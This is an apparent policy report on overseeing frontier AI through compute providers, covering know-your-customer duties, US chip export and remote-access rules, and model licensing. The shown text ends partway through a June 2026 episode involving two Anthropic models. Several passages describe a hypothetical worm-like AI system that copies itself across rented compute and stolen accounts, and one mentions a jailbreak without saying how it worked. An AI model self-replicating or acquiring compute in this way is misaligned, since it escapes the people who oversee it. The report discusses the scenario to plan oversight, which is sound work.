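# Using Compute and Cloud Providers in the Oversight of Frontier AI

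## Three oversight tasks and the companies that supply computing power

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Building and running these models takes the computing power, or "compute", of tens of thousands of specialised chips at once. A compute provider owns or operates data centres and supplies their compute to others or to its own AI teams. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft are the main kind. Since 2023, researchers and officials, mostly in the United States, have discussed whether governments could oversee frontier AI through these companies, much as they use banks to watch for money laundering.

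The first of three oversight tasks is monitoring, the continuing collection of information about who uses large amounts of compute and for what. Epoch AI, a private research group, already does a little of this. For *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its analysts study satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often use a site's cooling equipment to infer how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of these figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These methods can show that a site exists and roughly how big it is, but not what anyone is running inside.

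Verification means checking a developer's or state's claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. Suppose the law requires developers to report very large training runs, and a developer says it used its rented chips to train several small models and no large one. The company that rents out the chips could compare that statement with its own usage records and flag a mismatch, as Heim, Fist and colleagues propose in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

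Incident response means detecting, containing and investigating harm from an AI system after the harm has begun. A recurring example in the literature is an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and keeps acquiring compute to copy itself. Responders must find the machines it occupies, cut them off, and then work out who launched it.

### Permission controls and provider duties

Governments can use two kinds of legal tool for these tasks. Permission controls, which are licences and export controls, forbid an activity unless the government has authorised it. For instance, a company needs a licence to ship certain advanced AI chips to China from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Provider duties require compute providers to identify customers, keep records, check workloads (the jobs that customers run), report to the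 government or cut off access.

Much of the difference is timing. An official usually decides whether to grant a permission before the activity starts, then relies on someone else to notice if the holder breaks its terms. A provider deals with its customer for as long as the customer is renting. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim argued that once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or control its use, and the buyer can pool it with others. With rented compute, they argued, the provider sees how much each customer uses and can cut off supply at any moment. They were writing about a gap in the export controls of the time, which stopped Chinese firms from buying the chips but not from using the same chips through the cloud (a November 2026 US rule on remote access addresses this gap). Their argument is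 persuasive for rented chips but doesn't help a government worried about chips that a rival already owns.

The tools can also work together, with providers helping to enforce a permission control. Heim and colleagues suggest that the law could bar a provider from supplying compute for a very large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained approval.

### Why the computing sits in a few large places

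Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, and developers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A useful benchmark is 10^26 FLOP, which US policy later adopted as a reporting threshold. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI accelerator (a processor specialised for AI calculations), can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and Heim and colleagues assume that a training run gets 34% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than nine thousand years to reach the benchmark, and a developer would need about 38,000 of them to finish in 90 days. Heim and colleagues' estimate of around 60,000, based on the same assumption, looks high, but both figures are in the tens of thousands, which is more than any university department or small firm has.

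The chips must also be close together because, with current techniques, they exchange data throughout a large training run. Developers still need compute after training for inference, which means running the finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), inference used roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 because the company was serving around a billion people.

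Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 in Memphis currently has the most computing power, equivalent to nearly 1.5 million H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than San Diego uses on average.

In the supply chain, compute providers stand between the chip makers and the AI developers. They buy accelerators from firms such as Nvidia and AMD (Google and Amazon also design their own), add land, electricity, cooling and network connections, and rent out the result or keep it for themselves. Not many companies can afford to. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Beside these giants there are specialised chip-rental firms such as CoreWeave and Fluidstack, and there are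 AI developers that own their data centres. The categories leak into one another, as a few of the sites that Epoch AI tracks illustrate:

| Site | Owner | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Helios | CoreWeave | Microsoft |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |

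Microsoft, itself one of the largest cloud companies, rents from CoreWeave. SpaceXAI builds frontier models and also sells capacity to a competitor.

Verification depends heavily on who owns the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, so an outside company holds records of their consumption. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams mostly use their parent companies' machines, and a provider's report on that use is a company's report on itself. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for a little under half of the compute that the five leading US developers used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates, which have wide error bars. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to cover in-house computing, so that a company could not escape them by declaring that it has no customers. This would close the legal loophole, but the reports would still not come from an independent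 party.

### What a provider sees

A provider learns a good deal about its customers by running its business. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with them between October 2023 and February 2024. Every provider has account details such as names, payment data and internet addresses, some of which a customer can fake. It also has billing records of which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours, which are very hard to fake because the provider generates them. Providers also collect telemetry, the routine readings that engineers use to keep machines running properly. These readings cover power draw, traffic between machines and, at some providers, how hard each chip is working.

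Providers do not normally see a customer's code and data. They design their systems and write their contracts to prevent this access, with exceptions for maintenance and legal orders. A provider could therefore know that a customer kept 40,000 chips busy for three months, in a pattern typical of training, without knowing what the model had learned or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities.

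A 2025 case suggests how much a cloud provider can learn from business records. On 6 August, *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's response in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). Investigators reviewed financial statements, internal documents and messages, and other records, without opening the customer's files. They found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the customer's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services involved.

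Microsoft established a breach of its terms and acted on it without reading customer content, which is roughly what advocates of provider duties have in mind. But Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Seven weeks passed between the article and the announcement, which would be a very long time if the case had involved a frontier model out of control rather than surveillance and storage. Lawfare reported that Israeli officials told local media the unit had backed up its data before losing access.

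### Regulatory intermediaries and the four capacities

Political scientists call a company in this position a regulatory intermediary. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal observed in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017) that scholars usually picture regulation as a relationship between a regulator and a target. They proposed adding a third party, the intermediary, which may monitor the target or help put the rules into practice.

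Governments require airlines, for example, to maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified circumstances. Banks must likewise know who their customers are, keep records and act against illicit money flows. In some countries, telephone companies must retain information about their customers' communications for a fixed period in case the police need it later. Telephone companies are arguably the closest match for compute providers because they can keep a record of who called whom without listening to the call, whereas a bank sees the whole transaction.

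Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four capacities, and the airline's duties map onto them almost exactly.

Providers can act as *securers*, protecting models and the buildings that house them from theft and sabotage. Large providers already guard their sites and networks well enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but Heim and colleagues think these defences are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

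As *record keepers*, compute providers retain information about customers and usage. This role is the easiest to put into practice because providers already collect most of the information. It serves two of the oversight tasks, since regulators can use the records to follow trends when things are going well and to trace responsibility after an incident. A provider might keep the records private unless it receives a legal demand for them, or the law might require it to report very large training runs unprompted.

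*Verifiers* actively check who a customer is and whether its workload matches its description. Heim and colleagues judge that providers could probably confirm a customer's identity, the broad type of a large workload and how much compute it used. Providers cannot confirm more specific claims, such as that a developer ran a particular safety test, unless they inspect code and data or new hardware techniques let the customer prove the claim without revealing the rest of its code and data.

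Finally, providers can be *enforcers*, who restrict or withdraw compute. Providers routinely cut off accounts, but according to the proposal, they cannot currently cut off a particular model without seeing what the customer is running. This is a problem for one of the proposal's examples of enforcement, disabling a worm-like AI system. A provider could do that only after somebody had traced the system to an account, and if it had spread through many accounts under stolen names, the tracing would be most of the work.

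### The 2023 proposals and Executive Order 14110

In 2023 Brad Smith of Microsoft, who was among the first to suggest borrowing from bank regulation, called for developers of powerful AI to face know-your-customer (KYC) rules. These rules require a company to establish a customer's identity and ownership before or while serving it. US cloud companies did not have to do this, even for customers renting the most advanced chips. Egan and Heim published a fuller scheme in October 2023. Cloud providers would check and keep records on customers above a compute threshold and report high-risk ones to the Commerce Department.

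On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which turned part of this thinking into policy. The order contains three reporting requirements related to compute (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total power. This applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal networking, or about 100,000 H100s. The largest site in Epoch AI's data reached that size only in September 2024. The Commerce Department also had to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential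 for malicious cyber activity.

The department proposed those rules in early 2024. Heim and colleagues pointed out a gap in them. A cloud company would report on its foreign customers, but American developers would report on themselves, with nobody assigned to check.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). In a letter to Congress that March, he said that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, on which Biden had based the rules for foreign customers, remained in effect. Developers meanwhile exceeded the old reporting threshold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Union still has a compute threshold in force. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP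 is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the central premise of Biden's order, that cloud companies can reliably recognise and report the training runs that matter, as unverified. The order was in force for under fifteen months, too short a time to test this. There are also reasons to doubt that oversight should always go through cloud providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the objection that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, let people deploy AI without going through a handful of cloud companies. It also notes that monitoring individual queries to a model intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

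The evidence needs to establish whether licences and export controls can deliver monitoring, verification and incident response by themselves, or whether they work only when compute providers have a duty to carry out these tasks. The answer may differ from one task to another.

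## Export controls on chips and on rented computing

The United States has relied on export licences more than any other permission control in AI. Officials developed these licences for goods that cross a border, but since November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also used them to govern what foreign data centres do with their chips after delivery, which makes them close to a provider duty.

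### How an export licence works

Suppose a US company wants to ship servers full of Nvidia H100s to a data centre in Malaysia. It would first check how the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, classify the servers. The regulations put advanced AI chips in category 3A090 and servers that contain them in category 4A090. A chip falls into 3A090 mainly because of its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16).

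The company then checks where the servers are going and who will use them. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. Advanced chips need a licence to go to any of these countries or to Macau. They also need one, wherever they are going, if they are for a "restricted company", meaning one that has its headquarters in any of these places or whose ultimate parent does. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore a restricted company. The headquarters test dates from November 2023. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied, which settled a doubt created by the agency's retreat from a later rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

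Much depends on what the exporter knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter that strongly suspects the Malaysian data centre is a front cannot protect itself by not asking. The exporter has to resolve any warning signs, known as red flags, before it ships.

If the transaction needs a licence, the company applies and officials decide under a published policy. They start from a presumption of denial for some transactions and decide others case by case, and they can attach conditions to an approval.

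A company that ships without a required licence risks a fine. Crowell & Moring reported that in January 2026 BIS imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty on Exyte, a German engineering company whose Shanghai affiliate had admitted to causing an illegal transfer of semiconductor-related goods worth about $2.8 million. The penalty was a little over half the value of the goods, and tiny compared with the cost of an AI data centre. A foreign data centre operator probably has more to fear from losing its supply of chips, which BIS also threatens.

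### Renting what restricted companies could not buy

An analysis in the National Law Review (2026) explains how a gap opened in these controls. The October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover a Malaysian company that bought the chips for itself and rented them to Chinese customers. BIS had advised since 2009 that selling computing capacity was not an export. A Chinese developer that could not buy H100s could therefore apparently rent them lawfully in another country.

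The evidence that this happened on a large scale is mostly circumstantial. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular members of the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking well above what their economies would suggest. Import figures would look the same if smugglers were sending the chips on to China. According to the analysis, some smuggling probably did occur, but a company has little reason to smuggle chips if it can rent them openly.

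In June 2026, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to stop adversaries from "simply renting what they can't buy", in Gottheimer's words. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reporting seems weak, since a provider may not want to report a customer it earns money from.

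### The November 2026 rule

BIS went much further with its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies must comply in the meantime. The rule calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it concerns ordinary AI chips and models.

The central provision is a new section 744.24 of the regulations. It requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has knowledge that they are destined for a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP scores of all the chips in question. The usual licence exceptions do not apply, and BIS decides applications case by case.

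Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832, the H100's exact score, gives just under 758. A data centre therefore crosses the line when it makes 758 H100s available to restricted companies, or 95 servers of the usual eight-chip kind. Newer chips get there sooner, as the National Law Review analysis calculates:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
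| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells the B200 in racks of 72, and five racks are enough.

This is a low threshold by frontier standards. A 10^26 FLOP training run that takes 90 days on 38,000 H100s would take more than twelve years on 758. A low threshold makes sense if BIS expects customers to split their orders, but it measures only the capacity available to a customer, not how long the customer keeps it. A restricted company could rent 700 H100s all year, stay under the threshold, and perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. It could apparently do the same at several unconnected data centres at once. Splitting the chips up like this seriously hampers training but affects inference much less.

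The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which are sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single unit. An operator that ran 300 H100s in one city and 500 in another as one pool for a Chinese customer would be over the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add together chips rented by unrelated Chinese customers, such as two that rent 400 H100s each.

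#### Chips that have already arrived

Section 744.24 also applies to chips already inside a foreign data centre. Suppose the Malaysian operator lawfully imports its H100s for local customers and two years later starts renting 800 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. The operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original import. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the overseas data centres of American companies are not exempt.

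Operators already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days to comply. They must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough. The transition provision does not define the "significant volume" of computing power it refers to, although WilmerHale assumes that BIS means the 12 million threshold. Shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period.

#### Customers' customers

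The threshold counts computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" restricted companies. BIS explains that this includes renting to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to a restricted company. The last category could be very broad and, read literally, might include a Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s and sells a chatbot to a Chinese bank. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres will have to amend contracts to find out whom their customers serve.

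BIS makes the chip seller responsible for much of the checking. To show that it does not know of a forbidden use, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted parties directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Even when no licence is needed, the seller must warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains.

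BIS has thus created a know-your-customer duty for foreign data centres by threatening their suppliers. This method reaches companies that the US government does not directly regulate, and it works as long as those companies want American chips.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

A data centre can exceed the threshold without a licence if it provides the computing power solely for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products or content. BIS exempts these systems because it believes they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, and any use of it must be reported to BIS.

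The exemption is difficult to apply because it depends on what the customer runs, which providers do not normally look at. A customer could use the same chips to rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight.

#### Five newly licensed countries

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

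Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS every month. According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, each report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product and its category, its TPP, the quantity, and the date. Reports are due by the first business day of the following month. So BIS receives a monthly report on new chips if the data centre in Malaysia belongs to Microsoft, but a licence application, which it can refuse, if the owner is a Malaysian company.

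The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips manufactured at foreign factories.

### Asking for something in return

A licence is worth a lot of money to the applicant, so BIS can demand information and security in exchange. The most detailed example is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect that January. BIS previously applied a presumption of denial to sales of H200-class chips to China, but it now reviews them case by case if the exporter meets a long list of conditions.

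Some of these requirements protect American supply, such as the rule that total exports of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. Others resemble the duties that researchers have proposed for cloud providers. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list intended remote users with links to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that models trained on them will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's authorisation. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

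The laboratory test is the strongest of these conditions as verification because neither the buyer nor the seller controls the result. But it establishes only how powerful the chip is. The evidence for how the chip will be used in Shanghai is still the buyer's word, passed on by the exporter. BIS promises to confirm relevant parts of the certifications routinely by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could mean thorough checks or very light ones. Its own paperwork estimate isn't encouraging, since it expected about 100 extra applications a year to add 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes each.

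Conditions like these also produce no information when nobody wants the licence. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by late 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026).

#### The Gulf deals

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated a more generous arrangement. In May 2025, it agreed a framework with the United States that includes a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, nearly five times the power of Amazon's New Carlisle site. In July 2026, BIS allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive AI chips without individual licences. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) links this to the country's commitment to prevent diversion, its military support, and its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Oversight of AI is therefore only one of several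 things the United States seeks in return for these permissions.

Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, named the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 among the beneficiaries, along with Amazon, Apple and xAI. The two Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" by then or BIS decides otherwise. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define becoming a US company, so nobody outside the government seems to know what it involves. The deadline preserves some of the bargaining power that BIS would otherwise lose by giving up the right to review each shipment. Approval does not override controls on forbidden uses, so an approved company in Abu Dhabi would still need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese developer.

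Morgan Lewis also report that some Emirati companies built special compliance systems to meet American demands, under earlier authorisations, for physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against diversion. This is probably the best argument for using licensing to improve security, because the United States could not easily have obtained these changes by asking.

BIS can also vet and approve a named foreign company in advance through its "validated end user" programme. Exporters can then ship specified goods to that company without seeking a new licence each time. The November rule abolished the programme's data-centre version but left the general one in place.

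#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The data centre version came from a much larger scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with terms that depended on the destination, the quantity of computing power, and the security measures the recipient accepted. Customers could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also put export controls on the weights, or internal numbers, of certain advanced closed models.

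The Diffusion Rule was meant to use access to chips as an incentive. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how countries and companies willing to accept safety and security measures would get the large clusters they needed for training. Most of the duties were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The rule is therefore evidence of what officials thought they could ask for, but not of whether anyone would have complied.

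### Does BIS have the authority?

The November rule has a legal problem because BIS used to deny that it regulated cloud computing. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations). It reasoned that the provider does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The opinion, which lawyers have cited ever since, made an exception for providers who knew that their service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

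BIS also supported the *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill that would explicitly give it the power. The bill would add "remote access" to the exports, re-exports and transfers that BIS can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, when the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby News. The Senate has not voted on it, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. In December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence legislation, including one on chip location checks, but Eastland does not mention this bill among them.

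WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS acted without the law it had requested. This is awkward for the agency, although agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

BIS responds that the rule is a "logical extension of existing controls". Companies already needed a licence to export advanced chips for restricted companies, and the agency argues that the words "for an entity" had always included some remote users. On this reading, a chip shipped to Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company if that company was going to use more than half of the data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's advice that anyone who has broken this requirement should disclose it voluntarily. So if an operator relied on the 2009 opinion and rented 60% of its capacity to a Chinese developer in 2024, its suppliers may have been breaking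 the law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims about past deployments "contestable", which seems an understatement.

Some parts of the rule are easier to defend than others. BIS seems to have a strong case when a seller ships new chips to a data centre, because this is an ordinary export and export law has long taken account of what the recipient will do with the goods. The claim that an operator "transfers" a chip by renting it to a different customer is much harder to defend. If that claim is right, little of the 2009 opinion still applies to advanced chips. The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend because, as WilmerHale note, the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the required licence would lift. The stated consequence of missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which BIS could probably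 impose anyway.

The legal argument may not matter much for many data centres, because an operator that needs the next generation of Nvidia chips has a strong reason to comply now, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

Section 744.24 does not apply to chips that have never left the United States, so a Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in a Virginia data centre is outside the rule. The bill's definition has no such limit and appears to cover computers inside the country as well.

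### What export controls contribute to oversight

Export controls are most useful for monitoring where chips go. BIS learns from licence applications and monthly reports who is receiving advanced chips in the countries it is most concerned about, how many they receive, and who ultimately owns the recipient, none of which satellite images can show. The new customer checks add some information about who is renting the chips, but sellers and data centres hold most of the records and BIS has to ask for them. The checks also focus on links to restricted companies. If a British developer rented 50,000 H100s in Norway to train its own frontier model, the data centre would mainly have to check that the developer was not secretly a Chinese company.

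The information is weaker as verification because it passes through several parties. A customer reports its ownership to the data centre, which tells the chip seller, which tells BIS. The presumption of knowledge works well when a data centre withholds this information, but not when it lies. A front company whose ownership papers look in order could satisfy everyone in the chain. To detect it, BIS would need to compare the papers with records of payments and usage, which the provider holds.

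A licence also does not show how a permitted chip is being used. BIS can approve 10,000 chips for a hospital network in Brazil and would not learn from the licence if the operator used them to train a model for designing pathogens. It could attach a condition forbidding this, but someone at the data centre would still have to notice the breach.

Export controls are least useful for incident response. BIS can stop the next shipment, and the November rule lets it notify an individual company that a particular transaction needs a licence, but the operator has to turn off the machines. Section 744.24 gives the operator a legal reason to do so only if the computing power is going to a restricted company. An AI system that was copying itself across the accounts of Malaysian customers would not normally meet this test, however dangerous it was.

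Most frontier developers are American companies that train on chips in the United States. OpenAI needs no export licence to use the machines in Abilene, and neither does SpaceXAI in Memphis. If the government wants to decide whether those training runs go ahead, it has to license the developer or the model instead.

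## Licences for models and developers

A licensing law would bar companies from training or releasing certain AI models without a regulator's approval. The United States licenses drugs and aircraft this way, but not AI. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals for a new data centre than for the models they will build with it. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export law to impose something much like a licensing requirement on two of Anthropic's models, and both were offline within five hours.

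### How a licence would work

A licence could cover a developer or a single model. A developer licence would resemble an airline's operating certificate. The company would show that its staff, security and procedures are good enough, and could then train several models without applying again. A model licence would be closer to drug approval, because the developer would have to provide new evidence for each model.

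Whether it licenses models or developers, the law needs a test for when a licence is required, which could be based on compute or capability. Compute is easier to apply, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and its cloud provider can check the figure. But compute is a poor guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of it. Capability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, is closer to what officials worry about, but a regulator can measure it only once there is a model to test, which is too late to decide whether training should begin. A sensible law might use compute to decide who needs permission to train a model, and test results to decide who may release one.

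Suppose a developer applies for a licence to carry out a 10^26 FLOP training run in Texas. The application might state where the chips are, who owns them, and how the developer will protect the model's weights from theft. After training, the developer would submit the results of tests for dangerous abilities, ideally including some run by outsiders, and a plan for shutting the model down. The regulator could then attach conditions, such as keeping logs for a year and reporting serious incidents within a day. Inspectors would later check that the model on sale is the one the regulator approved. If it isn't, or if a dangerous flaw turns up, the regulator could suspend the licence and the developer would have to stop serving the model.

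Suspension is probably the hardest part of a licensing system to design. A regulator that must hold a hearing before suspending a licence may act too late, but one that can suspend on suspicion alone can do a company enormous damage by mistake.

### Notification, voluntary review and licensing

Under a licensing rule, a developer cannot go ahead with a model until the government approves it. Most existing rules for frontier models are less strict. Under a notification rule, the developer must tell the government about a model but need not wait for an answer. In a voluntary review, officials test the model before release if the developer agrees.

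| Measure | What the developer must do | Can the government stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing, but it can offer access before release | Not under this order |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a report at release and report serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce risks | Yes, by ordering its withdrawal or recall |
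| Commerce Department order of June 2026 | Get a licence before giving any foreign national access | Yes, by refusing the licence |

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It describes a voluntary review concerned mainly with hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

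Section 3 of the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), it had not published the framework by 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models instead. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

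California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a notification law. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model. It must also tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers, but it cannot block a release. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would override state frontier safety laws for three years. In exchange, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety information and accept independent verification.

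The European Union has gone further. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission has no general power to approve a model before release, so the developer does not have to wait. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models through its AI Office, which can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

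### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is extremely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence.

Governments and private testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the release. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the US government had approved the release. Relations between the company and the government were still poor, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year in a dispute over military uses of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added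 about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved to receive its Mythos model. The NSA was already pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

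Accounts of the next few hours differ. Herrera and Nolan report that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline and then imposed the controls. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) cites a person close to the company, who said that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and had not received detailed concerns before the order. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (IAPP) repeats a senior White House official's statement to Politico that officials had been "begging them for hours" and used export controls as a last resort.

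The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

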